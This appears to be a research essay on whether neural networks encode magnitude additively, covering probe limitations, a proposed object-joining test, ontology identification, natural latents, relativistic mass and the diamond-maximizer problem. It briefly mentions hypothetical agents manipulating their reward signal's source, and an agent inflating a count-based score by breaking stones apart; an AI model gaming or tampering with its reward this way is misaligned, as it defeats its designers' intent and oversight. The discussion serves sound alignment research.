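Language models also encode magnitude, and the evidence suggests that their most prominent code for it is not additive. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found that distances between the internal codes for numbers from 1 to 1,000 followed differences in the logarithms more closely than differences in the numbers. If a code were exactly logarithmic, the codes for 2 and 3 would sum to the code for 6, not 5. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the language parts of several models that also process images. A logarithm fitted their codes for 1 to 100 with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can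 Say* (2026), linear probes recovered the logarithm almost perfectly on one dataset but with an R² of only 0.51 on another. Other codes are periodic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in many kinds of language model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), as described in *Close enough?* (2026), found that models place numbers on a helix and add by combining two helices. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles sum to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses periodic codes of this kind to compute sums, with the help of just 28 neurons in one layer. So a model may be able to add numbers without an additive code for their size.

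### What a high probe score leaves open

Suppose a network stores z = m², and the training masses are spread evenly between 1 and 2 kg. The variance of m is 1/12, the variance of m² is 0.756, and the covariance between them is 0.25. The best linear probe therefore has a slope of 0.25/0.756, or 0.331, and predicts

mass = 0.728 + 0.331z.

The probe's R² is 0.25²/(0.756 × 1/12), or 0.993. It still makes large errors when bodies are joined, even though most studies would count a score this high as a success.

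| Body | True mass | Code m² | Probe reading | Sum of the parts' readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg body | 1 kg | 1 | 1.06 | |
| 2 kg body | 2 kg | 4 | 2.05 | |
| Two 1 kg bodies joined | 2 kg | 4 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| 1 kg and 2 kg bodies joined | 3 kg | 9 | 3.71 | 3.11 |
| Two 2 kg bodies joined | 4 kg | 16 | 6.02 | 4.10 |

The score is high because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. If the network stored ln m instead, the R² would be 0.992, and the probe would read the two joined 2 kg bodies as 2.95 kg. The two networks have almost the same probe score, but one reading of the joined pair is twice the other. The problem is also hard to detect when the total is small. Two joined 1 kg bodies stay within the training range, and their reading differs from the sum of the separate readings by only 0.07.

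A wider range of masses helps less than one might expect. If the masses are spread evenly from zero up to any maximum, a linear probe on m² still has an R² of 0.94. In PokeWorld, masses run from 0.5 to 3 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a code exactly proportional to mass would score 0.95 on a probe for log mass. Tan and colleagues would have needed scores close to 1 to tell a linear code from a logarithmic one, but their highest score for the six versions was 0.29.

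A probe can also fit perfectly just because the network has far more dimensions than there are numbers to fit. Cacioli's probe fit 26 numbers using 4,096 dimensions, so its R² was 1.0 at every layer and could not show which layers represent magnitude best. Cacioli also suggests that some researchers found linear codes for numbers where others found logarithmic ones because short stretches of a curve are nearly straight.

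### A test that joins objects

None of these studies joined two bodies and compared the code of the pair with the codes of its parts. The closest precedents are Feucht and colleagues' work on sums of numbers, which concerns symbolic arithmetic, and Batatia and colleagues' test with two distant metal slabs, which concerns networks trained on labelled energies. The following experiment could test whether a world model's code for mass is additive.

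The experimenter needs a way to combine bodies that doesn't change how they look, since otherwise the network might respond to size or shape. She could hide loads inside identical closed boxes and have a robot push the boxes. In a simulator, the loads should be separate bodies fixed inside the box, so that the laws of motion determine how the box responds. If she gave a single object a mass of a + b, she would be doing the addition herself.

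She also needs one number from the network's state. A probe trained only to pick the heavier of two loads would be enough, because she will correct any curvature later. She fixes this probe before the test, records each load under many different pushes, and takes the median code. The median is safer than the average because an increasing transformation doesn't change which recording is in the middle.

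1. **Encode the parts and the whole.** She records the codes of load a, load b and both together. If the code of the pair equals the sum of the other two for many different pairs, the readout itself is additive. If not, she continues, because a relabelling may still be.
2. **Check the order.** Any list of numbers has a consistent order, so she has to check something more demanding. The same loads should come in the same order for every kind of push and every background, and the order should match that of their masses.
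3. **Check commutativity and associativity.** Swapping the positions of a and b in the box should not change the code. Nor should it matter whether a is bundled with b before c is added, or b with c before a is added.
4. **Check monotonicity and positivity.** If a has a higher code than b, then a with c should have a higher code than b with c, for every c. Adding a load should also raise the code. A network that stored the average mass of the loads would fail this second check.
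5. **Build a standard sequence.** She chooses a small unit load and encodes one copy, two copies, three copies and so on.
6. **Relabel.** She gives every other load the largest number of copies whose code does not exceed its own.
7. **Test the labels on new combinations.** For pairs that she did not use in building the sequence, the label of the pair should equal the sum of the separate labels, or be one higher because of rounding.

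Suppose the network stores m², the boxes have negligible mass, and the unit is 0.1 kg. The code for n copies of the unit is then (0.1n)², so the codes are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on. Suppose also that two loads have the codes 3 and 5.

| Load | Code | Nearest codes in the sequence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2.89 for 17 copies, 3.24 for 18 | 17 |
| b | 5 | 4.84 for 22 copies, 5.29 for 23 | 22 |
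| a and b together | 15.75 | 15.21 for 39 copies, 16.00 for 40 | 39 |

The labels add up exactly, since 17 + 22 = 39, but the codes sum to 8, which would be the code of a 28-unit load. Since n copies have the code (0.1n)², a load's label is ten times the square root of its code, rounded down. The label is the load's mass in tenths of a kilogram, so the relabelling recovers m from m².

If the boxes have noticeable mass, the method still works as long as she uses the same kind of box throughout and counts up from an empty one. With a 1 kg box, for example, the code for n units is (1 + 0.1n)². The labels then measure the load without the box, and they add as before.

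The standard sequence alone is not evidence of addition, because she chose the labels so that the one for five copies is the sum of those for two and three. The evidence comes from unequal loads, most strongly from different combinations with the same total. For example, a 17-unit load with a 22-unit load should have the same code as a 10-unit load with a 29-unit load. She can make this comparison even for totals heavier than any in her standard sequence.

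She should also vary what the loads are made of. Adding copies of one unit increases mass, volume and number together, and all three are additive. A network that counted loads would pass the test of sums but fail the check on order, because it would give a light load and a heavy load the same code. A network that stored volume might pass every test if all the loads had the same density. Small heavy loads and large light ones would show whether the network stored mass or volume.

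### Noise and unfamiliar objects

Real codes vary between recordings, so none of these conditions will hold exactly. Suppose the code is ln m and single recordings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The codes for 20 and 21 copies differ by ln(21/20), or about 0.049, so one recording is not enough to distinguish them. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the median of 25 recordings has a standard error of about 0.0125, small enough to detect the difference. For a code of m², the gaps grow with the number of copies, so the same noise makes light loads the hardest to distinguish.

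The readouts in PokeWorld are far noisier than this. An R² of 0.29 for log mass leaves a typical error of about 0.44 in ln m, or a factor of about 1.5 in mass, while doubling the mass changes ln m by only 0.69. An experimenter would need to average a great many recordings to test sums with such a readout, and averaging would not remove an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by a particular kind of push.

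Noise can also produce false violations. If two loads have nearly equal codes, adding a third will sometimes reverse their order by chance. The experimenter can estimate how often this happens by recording the same loads twice and counting the reversals between the two sets of recordings. A violation of monotonicity matters only if reversals are clearly more common when she adds a load than when she repeats the measurement.

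Joined bodies may also be unlike anything in the training data. The models in PokeWorld trained on single objects with masses of up to 3. Two objects of mass 2 would total 4, and a failure there could mean that the code is not additive or just that the training data had no object that heavy. The experimenter can separate these explanations by starting with light loads. With a unit of 0.5, she could combine up to six copies within the training range before testing heavier totals. Hidden loads help here too, because a box with two loads looks the same as a box with one.

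She could instead include joined loads in the training data and hold back some combinations. A network that had learned a separate code for each familiar pair would fail on the new ones. This tests whether a network trained on such data can learn to add, but it gives weaker evidence about an existing model trained on ordinary video.

A failure is also hard to interpret if the recordings contain too little information. To check for this, the experimenter can adapt Tan and colleagues' comparison network by training a separate network, with labels, to predict the total load from the same recordings. If that network succeeds but the world model's code fails, the problem probably lies in the world model or in the readout. If both fail, the pushes may have been too weak to reveal the mass.

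### Checking that the code affects predictions

A code could pass all these checks and still have no effect on the model's predictions. An experimenter can test this by changing the code and seeing whether the predictions change accordingly. Feucht and colleagues did this for sums in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answers a question such as which month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from such questions into ordinary addition problems. The model then gave the sum from the month question in over 60% of cases, including cases where its answer was exactly 100 too high.

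For a world model, the experimenter could take the state for load a, replace its code for mass with the code for a and b together, and have the model predict the effect of the same push. In the example above, the label rises from 17 to 39, so the predicted change in velocity should fall to 17/39, or about 44%, of its previous value. If the prediction doesn't change, the model may not use the code.

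She may also have changed too little of the state, as Joseph and colleagues did when they altered only one of the many dimensions that encode direction. Or she may have chosen the wrong layer. Cacioli shifted a language model's internal states along the direction that represents magnitude. In the early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest, this affected the model's comparisons of quantities 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions did. In the later layers, where the pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

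The experimenter can also test the model's forecasts directly and leave its internal state alone. Suppose she gives resting loads of 1, 2 and 3 kg the same push, an impulse of 6 newton-seconds. Their velocities should change by 6, 3 and 2 metres per second. Mass is inversely proportional to the change in velocity, so the reciprocals of the changes for the two lighter loads add up to the reciprocal for the heaviest: 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. If the model's forecasts for two separate loads and for the same two loads joined together satisfy this relation, mass is additive in its predictions, whatever scale its internal code uses.

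Current models may well fail this version of the test. In the standard PokeWorld model that received the object's position and velocity, the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 5% as strongly as it should have. Such a model would predict nearly the same motion for a, for b and for the pair. But Tan and colleagues also found that the fault can lie in the prediction stage rather than the internal state. They took the model with the extra training targets, froze its internal state and trained new prediction stages on it. Stages trained to predict future codes had a forecast ratio of 0.18 for mass, while stages trained to predict the effect of a push directly reached 0.60. An experimenter who finds an additive code but poor forecasts could therefore try retraining the prediction stage before concluding that the code is useless to the model.

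## Matching a quantity between two ontologies

The experimenter with the boxes was matching a network's code to a quantity she already understood. An agent that replaces its model of the world has a similar task, because it must restate any goal stated in the old model's variables in terms of the new ones. An ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing that an agent's model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding what a goal stated in one ontology refers to in another.

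In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, its goal is no longer well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. He considers having the agent pursue a reward signal instead, since the agent's inputs stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because the reward is only a proxy for the changes the builders want, and the agent might manipulate the signal's source.

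### A map between two sets of states

De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent needs a map φ from each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old model. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution.

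To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones and requires that each model simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The translated prediction should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings for matching states. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. Renaming the states does not change the result.

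He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten random starts was as follows.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Old distance from the left end, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
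| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |

The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as de Blanc thought it should.

The last column, which is not part of his test, shows what would happen to a goal about an amount, such as being as many steps as possible from the left end. The translated distances are in the right order, but the first step is worth 1 and the second only 0.5, so distance no longer adds up over steps as it did in the old ontology. The method has to fit five cells into four, and its criterion doesn't require equal steps to stay equal.

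De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. He leaves continuous models, which a quantity like mass would need, to later work. But if both models included joining two objects as an action, the same criterion would favour maps that preserve the results of joining.

### Latents that every other model must contain

De Blanc takes two models and searches for a map between them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a map is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents. They state two conditions on a latent:

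- Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature precisely from any chunk containing many molecules, and once we know it, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent.

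The main theorem is that a latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. To prove the exact case, let M satisfy mediation and let R satisfy redundancy, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if R takes a single value for each value of M.

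If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of Bob's latent, provided Bob's satisfies mediation. Nothing weaker would guarantee this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because once either is known, no dependence between them is left to explain. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone only if it satisfies redundancy.

*Natural Latents* also covers approximate cases, with errors measured in bits of entropy. For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Both batches usually have the same majority, but they may differ when the bias is near one half, which gives a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions.

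*Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains how to apply this to a neural network. Suppose the network predicts the rolls of a biased die as well as Alice does, and a researcher finds internal values such that, given those values, the first 100 rolls are independent of the next 100. The values must then approximately encode the die's bias, and possibly more. If the researcher can also estimate the values from either set of rolls, the bias approximately determines them.

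Redundancy is a strict condition, and Wentworth and Lorell have tried to relax it. An earlier version of the theory used latents that can keep some randomness of their own, but its guarantees were weaker. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a latent approximately exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so the question is still open.

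### The scale that the guarantee carries

If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents isomorphic. These functions need not preserve order. Suppose Alice records the temperature of a gas in whole kelvins, and Bob stores the same three digits in reverse. Alice's 293 and 301 become Bob's 392 and 103. Each number determines the other, but Bob's number is higher for the colder gas.

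So the guarantee gives only what Stevens called a nominal scale, whose numbers serve as labels, like those on football shirts. If we also assume that the translation is continuous, it must either rise throughout or fall throughout, which gives an ordinal scale, possibly reversed. Measuring errors in bits doesn't help, because entropy depends on how probable the mistakes are, not on their size. Confusing 300 K with 301 K counts as much as confusing it with 600 K if the two mistakes are equally likely.

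Temperature is also an intensive quantity, and extensive quantities can fail the redundancy condition for natural latents. Helium gas at atmospheric pressure has about 152 joules of thermal energy per litre. If we divide 4 litres into parts of 1 and 3 litres, the parts have 152 and 456 joules. These energies differ, so neither is a natural latent over the two parts. The energy density of 152 joules per litre is the same in both, but it is intensive.

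The total of 608 joules can satisfy redundancy if both agents know the sizes of the parts, because someone who examines the 1-litre part can multiply its energy by 4 to get the total. But the theorem then gives no way to distinguish the total from the temperature, because in a fixed container with a fixed amount of gas, each determines the other. Both are therefore natural latents, and they are isomorphic. If the size of the second part is unknown, the first part does not determine the total.

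A total can be a natural latent more easily between two times than between two parts of a system. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system in which one component of the state is almost certainly conserved over some period, while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The states at the start and end each determine the conserved component, and are approximately independent given it. The energy of a sealed box of gas would therefore be a natural latent between the two times. Any one-to-one function of that energy would be one too, and a network trained only to output a constant has the same freedom to choose among such functions.

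### A missing concept of magnitude

On the forum LessWrong, a user called tailcalled told Wentworth that the theory of natural abstractions had no concept of magnitude that applies across different kinds of thing. Tailcalled argued that a learner might discover such a concept very late, because knowing that energy is conserved is only one of many things that improve predictions. Wentworth agreed that this was an open problem and suggested two approaches.

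The first approach is to treat each binary digit of a number as a separate variable. Higher-order digits would often be natural latents even when lower-order ones are not. For example, two kitchen scales that read 1,003 and 1,001 grams agree on the first eight of ten binary digits. Wentworth himself objects that binary digits are a very artificial choice. Readings of 1,023 and 1,025 grams are just as close, but written with eleven binary digits, they agree only on the last digit.

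tailcalled also objects that digits don't reflect how much more large things matter. A hundred gram-scale patterns should matter about a tenth as much as one kilogram-scale pattern. This comparison assumes that grams are additive, so it shows why a scale is needed but not how to find one.

Wentworth's second route uses maximum entropy. Given the average values of certain quantities, called features, the maximum-entropy distribution adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. For a gas with a known average energy, it is the Boltzmann distribution, the exponential formula for a system in equilibrium. *Maxent and Abstractions* (Wentworth, 2022) suggests that in most real systems, the detailed state follows such a distribution once the natural abstractions are known, and that the features are sums over local terms. These features would provide an additive structure, as sufficient statistics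 do when they are sums.

The natural abstractions would be equivalent to the Lagrange multipliers, the coefficients of the features in the formula. For a gas, the feature is energy and its coefficient is the inverse temperature, up to sign. The variable that two agents are guaranteed to share would then be intensive, and it would multiply the additive quantity.

*Maxent and Abstractions* gives two incomplete arguments for this picture. In one, information spreads outward through nested boundaries. Only information about conserved quantities survives, so the distribution should approach maximum entropy given the averages of those quantities. But the argument treats information as moving along one dimension, so it cannot show that the features are sums over different places.

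The other argument involves resampling a system's variables one at a time, which erases all information except what many variables share. A generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem then gives nearly the right formula, with extra terms for a few exceptional variables. It is also unclear whether both arguments lead to the same abstractions when their conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth told tailcalled that several attempts to complete this route had failed, though each had made progress.

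Replying to Wentworth, tailcalled suspected that magnitudes have to come from something like a conservation law or a diffusion process, rather than from probabilities alone. According to tailcalled, our uncertainty about most natural quantities is roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are roughly Gaussian. The probabilities then fix the quantity only up to a power, as they did when log mass was Gaussian. This leaves at best a log-interval scale, on which addition has no meaning.

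The argument seems right where its premise holds, but the premise has exceptions. In thermal equilibrium, the exponential formula holds for energy but not for energy raised to any other power. So the maximum-entropy method might recover an additive scale for energy in equilibrium but not for the sizes of companies or stones.

### A proposal based on energy

In *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, tailcalled later proposed building magnitude into the representation from the start. In the main example, a video of moving cubes, scratches and lighting may account for more of the information than the cubes' motion does, but a scratch displaces very little mass and the light carries very little energy. A good representation should therefore correlate with the energy of the system, at least more than it maximises information about the observations.

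According to the post, a network has no access to the true energy in a picture, and nobody has found a loss function that would make up for this. Using correlation is also circular. Correlation rewards a code for being a linear function of energy, so it favours the right scale only if the target energies are already on that scale.

One commenter objected that conservation of energy is not as arbitrary as tailcalled had claimed, because it follows from simple properties of the environment. In reply, tailcalled pointed out that symmetry in time does not imply conservation without further assumptions, such as Hamiltonian mechanics, which the usual toy models of agents do not satisfy. Even where energy is conserved, tracking it is useful only if we can assign it to particular things, and Noether's theorem does not guarantee that we can. Assigning it can be difficult, as in the earlier example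 where the shares given to individual atoms were arbitrary.

The commenter also objected that agents don't care about most energy. The oceans contain a great deal of energy, but almost none of it can do work, so agents should care about free energy, which can. Tailcalled agreed that free energy is especially important but said it is also easy to get, since most people have a power outlet and a snack cabinet. The objection changes which quantity a model should track, but the model still needs to add it. If two separate systems have the same surroundings, their free energies add just as their energies do.

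Another commenter suggested letting a model learn by pushing the cubes around. tailcalled replied that pushing also causes scratches, and thought that a model trained to predict would still be optimized to predict them. A follow-up, *the causal backbone conjecture* (August 2024), argues that agents must at least model the largest flows of limited resources such as mass and energy, because the causes with more resources tend to prevail. The conjecture gives no procedure for finding a scale.

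### Translations that preserve joining

Data on combined objects can supply the scale that natural latents leave open. Suppose a translation h takes Alice's values for mass to Bob's codes. When two bodies are joined, Alice's model adds their masses, while Bob's combines their codes by some rule, written ⊕. We now require h to preserve order and to carry joined bodies to joined bodies:

h(x + y) = h(x) ⊕ h(y).

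If h₁ and h₂ both meet this requirement, we can translate a mass into Bob's codes with h₁ and back with the inverse of h₂. The round trip preserves order and sums, so by Cauchy's equation it can only multiply masses by a constant. The translation is therefore unique up to a choice of unit, which we can fix by matching one body in both models.

Suppose Bob's model stores the square of the mass. To combine two codes, it takes their square roots, adds them and squares the result.

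| Translation | Codes for 1 kg and 2 kg | Codes combined by Bob's rule | Code for 3 kg | Preserves joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 and 4 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 4x² | 4 and 16 | 36 | 36 | Yes |
| x³ | 1 and 8 | 14.7 | 27 | No |

The second translation doubles each body's mass value, which is a change of unit. An isomorphism between natural latents could take any of the three forms.

If Alice and Bob can observe the same bodies, they could also build the translation as a table, one body at a time. But a table for crates of 1 to 5 kg doesn't contain the code for a 50 kg crate. If the translation preserves joining, they can find that code by combining ten 5 kg crates in Bob's model.

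Joining also addresses tailcalled's original complaint about things of different kinds. Suppose that Bob's codes do add, but that we allow one translation s for stones, another w for water and a third t for mixed loads. A stone of mass x joined with a quantity of water of mass y then requires

t(x + y) = s(x) + w(y).

Setting y to zero shows that t and s differ only by a constant, and setting x to zero shows the same for t and w. Cauchy's equation then makes all three functions linear with the same slope, so stones and water must share a unit. Lieb and Yngvason's entropies for water and hydrogen share a unit for a similar reason.

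This assumes that we know which operation in the other model corresponds to joining. If Alice lays rods end to end and Bob's model uses Ellis's right-angle method, no translation that maps each rod to itself can preserve joining. We also need to know the order of the masses, because mass and volume both add when bodies are joined, and joining alone would not exclude a quantity that mixes the two.

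We may also have to match the way each model describes the whole. McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*, notes that the textbook derivation of additive mass assumes that all the parts of a body accelerate together. Suppose a force of 6 newtons acts on a 1 kg body that has a slack string tied to a 3 kg body at rest. The 1 kg body accelerates at 6 metres per second squared and the 3 kg body does not move. If we use the midpoint as the pair's position, the pair accelerates at 3, so its mass seems to be 2 kg. If we use the centre of mass, it accelerates at 1.5, which gives 4 kg. But the centre of mass weights each position by mass and divides by the total mass, so McQueen argues that using it to prove additivity is circular.

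### Mass after Newton

When scientists replaced Newtonian mechanics with relativity, they had to match mass between two ontologies, and they found that masses add only approximately. For example, the values in Vanier College's *Atomic Masses* show that a helium-4 atom has slightly less mass than two hydrogen atoms and two neutrons, even though it has the same number of protons, neutrons and electrons.

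| | Mass (atomic mass units) |
|---|---|
| Two hydrogen atoms | 2.015650 |
| Two neutrons | 2.017330 |
| Sum of the parts | 4.032980 |
| One helium-4 atom | 4.002603 |
| Difference | 0.030377 |

A helium atom is about 0.75% lighter than its separate parts. This difference, called the mass defect, corresponds to the energy released when the parts bind together. Mississippi State University's *Mass Defect and Energy* gives this energy as 28.3 million electronvolts, which is also the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart.

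No relabelling of mass that preserves order can make it exactly additive. The four separate particles and the helium atom have the same parts, so an additive quantity must give them the same total. But the separate particles have more mass than the atom, so any relabelling that preserves order must give them a higher value.

In special relativity, the mass M of a group of particles that do not interact depends on their energies Eᵢ and momenta pᵢ:

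M = √((ΣEᵢ/c²)² − (Σpᵢ/c)²),

where c is the speed of light. The energies and momenta add, and the mass is calculated from their totals. Two 1 kg bodies that travel side by side have a combined mass of 2 kg. If they fly apart, each at 60% of the speed of light, their momenta cancel and their combined mass is 2.5 kg.

Newton's mass was supposed to add exactly, stay the same at every speed and match the readings of a balance. No quantity in relativity has all three properties.

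| Candidate | Adds when helium forms | Same at every speed | Matches a balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | No, 0.75% is missing | Yes | Yes |
| Relativistic mass (total energy divided by c²) | Yes, if we count the energy that leaves | No | Yes, for bodies at rest |
| Number of protons and neutrons | Yes | Yes | To within about 1% |

McQueen takes Newton's "mass" to refer to rest mass, as most physicists now use the word, and concludes that the quantity Newton believed to be additive is not additive. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the word refers partially to both rest mass and relativistic mass, and determinately to neither. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend went further and denied that classical mechanics can be deduced from relativity. Rivadulla disputes their view in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality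 of Theory Change*.

The measurement theorems do not settle this dispute, but they show what each choice gives up. Requiring a translation to preserve sums exactly selects relativistic mass or the number of particles, while requiring it to preserve balance readings selects rest mass. The fact that rest mass is not additive also supports Perry's view that the additivity of mass depends on the laws of motion, since it disappeared when physicists changed those laws.

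How close rest mass comes to being additive depends on how the parts are joined. When an electron binds to a proton to form a hydrogen atom, UNSW calculates a mass defect of 1.47 × 10⁻⁸ atomic mass units, or about 15 parts in a billion. Putting two stones in the same box changes their total mass by a far smaller fraction. So if "joined" means placed in the same box, a translation from Newton's mass to rest mass preserves joining to within the precision of any ordinary balance, but if it means fused into one nucleus, the translation is off by nearly 1%.

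## Stating a value about amounts in a model's variables

Once they had relativity, physicists could decide whether Newton's "mass" should become rest mass or relativistic mass. A designer who gives an agent a goal about an amount has to settle such questions before knowing which variables the agent's model will contain. The usual example is the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical agent that makes as much diamond as it can.

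In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes specifying an agent that maximizes the amount of diamond as an open problem, even with unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it has a crisp physical definition, so the difficulty can't come only from the complexity of human values. In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano doubted that the problem is much easier than specifying what we really care about.

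Under Yudkowsky's definition, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as a carbon atom. The agent's utility is the sum, over all carbon atoms, of the time each spends bonded in this way, measured by a clock travelling with the atom. One atom bonded for ten years therefore counts as much as ten atoms bonded for one year.

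A companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, describes two obstacles. We may not know what diamond is ultimately made of or how the agent's model represents it. If the model listed every atom with its type and bonds, the designer could write a function that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But a program that predicts a camera's signal accurately could represent the world in any format, and no general rule extracts the number of diamonds from that representation.

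A value stated in a model's variables can fail even when their format is known. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it finds evidence of protons and neutrons, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

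### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People wanted diamonds, for example, long before anyone knew about carbon atoms. Yet people care about the things themselves, and would not be satisfied if an AI merely convinced them that others were happy.

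The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to these latents. Some may correspond to nothing, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but an AI with a better model may have no variable that her goal applies to.

To state a goal about an amount, we need to know how a variable encodes the amount, as well as which variable to use. The guarantee for natural latents, for example, matches two variables only up to a one-to-one function. An agent could have a variable that tracks only diamond and still store the mass m as m².

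### Three decisions that a wrong scale reverses

Suppose a designer wants as many kilograms of diamond as possible on average, and the agent's code ranks the amount at any one site correctly. If the agent only chooses between amounts it knows for certain at a single site, the scale makes no difference, because the largest amount has the largest code whether m kilograms is coded as m, m² or log m. But the agent can choose wrongly when it has to average or add codes.

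| Options | Kilograms | What the agent computes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a chance each of 1 or 8 kg, or 5 kg for certain | 4.5 on average, or 5 | Average of m² | 32.5 or 25 |
| 5 kg at one site, or 3 kg at each of two sites | 5 or 6 | Sum of m² | 25 or 18 |
| 2 kg at each of two sites, or 6 kg at one site | 4 or 6 | Sum of m + 3 | 10 or 9 |

In each row, the agent chooses the first option, which has less diamond.

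The error can compound over repeated gambles. Suppose someone keeps offering the agent a 30% chance of doubling its diamond and a 70% chance of losing it all. Each offer reduces the average mass to 60% of what it was, but multiplies the average of m² by 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, so the agent accepts. After ten offers, it has about 6 chances in a million of having any diamond left. With a logarithmic code, the agent makes the opposite mistake and prefers a certain 3 kg to the gamble between 1 and 8 kg, because ln 3 is 1.10 and the average of ln 1 and ln 8 is 1.04.

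The third reversal has a different cause, because m + 3 is not curved. If a code is rm + s, with r positive, the codes of n sites sum to r times the total mass, plus ns. If the list of sites is fixed and empty sites count too, ns is the same for every option. In the table, counting the empty second site would add 3 to the score of the 6 kg option, which would then win by 12 to 10. The constant s matters only when the number of sites counted varies, for example because the agent can open new ones. The agent could then spread 6 kg over 1,000 sites and score 3,006 without making any diamond.

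The scale that the agent needs therefore depends on its decisions.

| Decision | Scale required | What can remain arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| The largest certain amount at one site | Ordinal | Any increasing transformation |
| Gambles on the amount at one site | Interval | The unit and the zero |
| Totals over a fixed list of sites | Interval, with the same unit at every site | The shared unit and the zero at each site |
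| Totals when the number of sites can vary | Ratio, with the same unit at every site | The shared unit |

### Counting atoms

Yudkowsky's definition avoids the choice of scale by counting atoms. Suppes and Zinnes call counting an absolute scale, since it leaves no arbitrary unit or zero. The *Report of the CCU/CCQM Workshop* (2023), from a meeting of measurement scientists, illustrates this with the example of communicating with a distant civilisation. We could tell them how many things there are with only the number and a description of the things, but to tell them how long something is, we would first have to explain how to construct a metre.

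Counts of collections that share no members also add without any further measurement. A model with only ordinal variables could provide such a count if it represents objects one at a time. Suppose it scores every diamond higher than any other object. Squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change which objects are counted as diamonds, as long as the threshold is transformed in the same way. The count needs only a yes or no for each object, and addition comes from combining the collections.

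Counting requires agreement about what qualifies as one thing. The workshop report contrasts an amount of nickel, whose atoms are all alike apart from isotopes we can specify, with a number of fish, which may mean little until we say which fish qualify. The report also warns that expressing every count in the same unit, "one", can make adding unlike things, such as photons and electrons, seem acceptable. For the same reason, an agent scored on the number of stones it has could add its counts correctly and still raise its score by breaking large stones into small ones.

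Even carbon atoms have boundary cases. Arbital discusses how an agent whose goal was set before neutrons were discovered should treat carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has a heavier nucleus. Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon-14 as carbon, but the discovery of neutrons does not require the agent to do so.

A less obvious case is the surface of a diamond, where atoms have fewer than four carbon neighbours and so don't count. Fewer than one atom in a million is on the surface of a 1 gram stone, but roughly one in ten is in a grain 5 nanometres across. If two such grains lie side by side, their counts add exactly. If they bond into one, the counts add only approximately, because some surface atoms gain their missing neighbours and the new grain contains more diamond than the two did separately.

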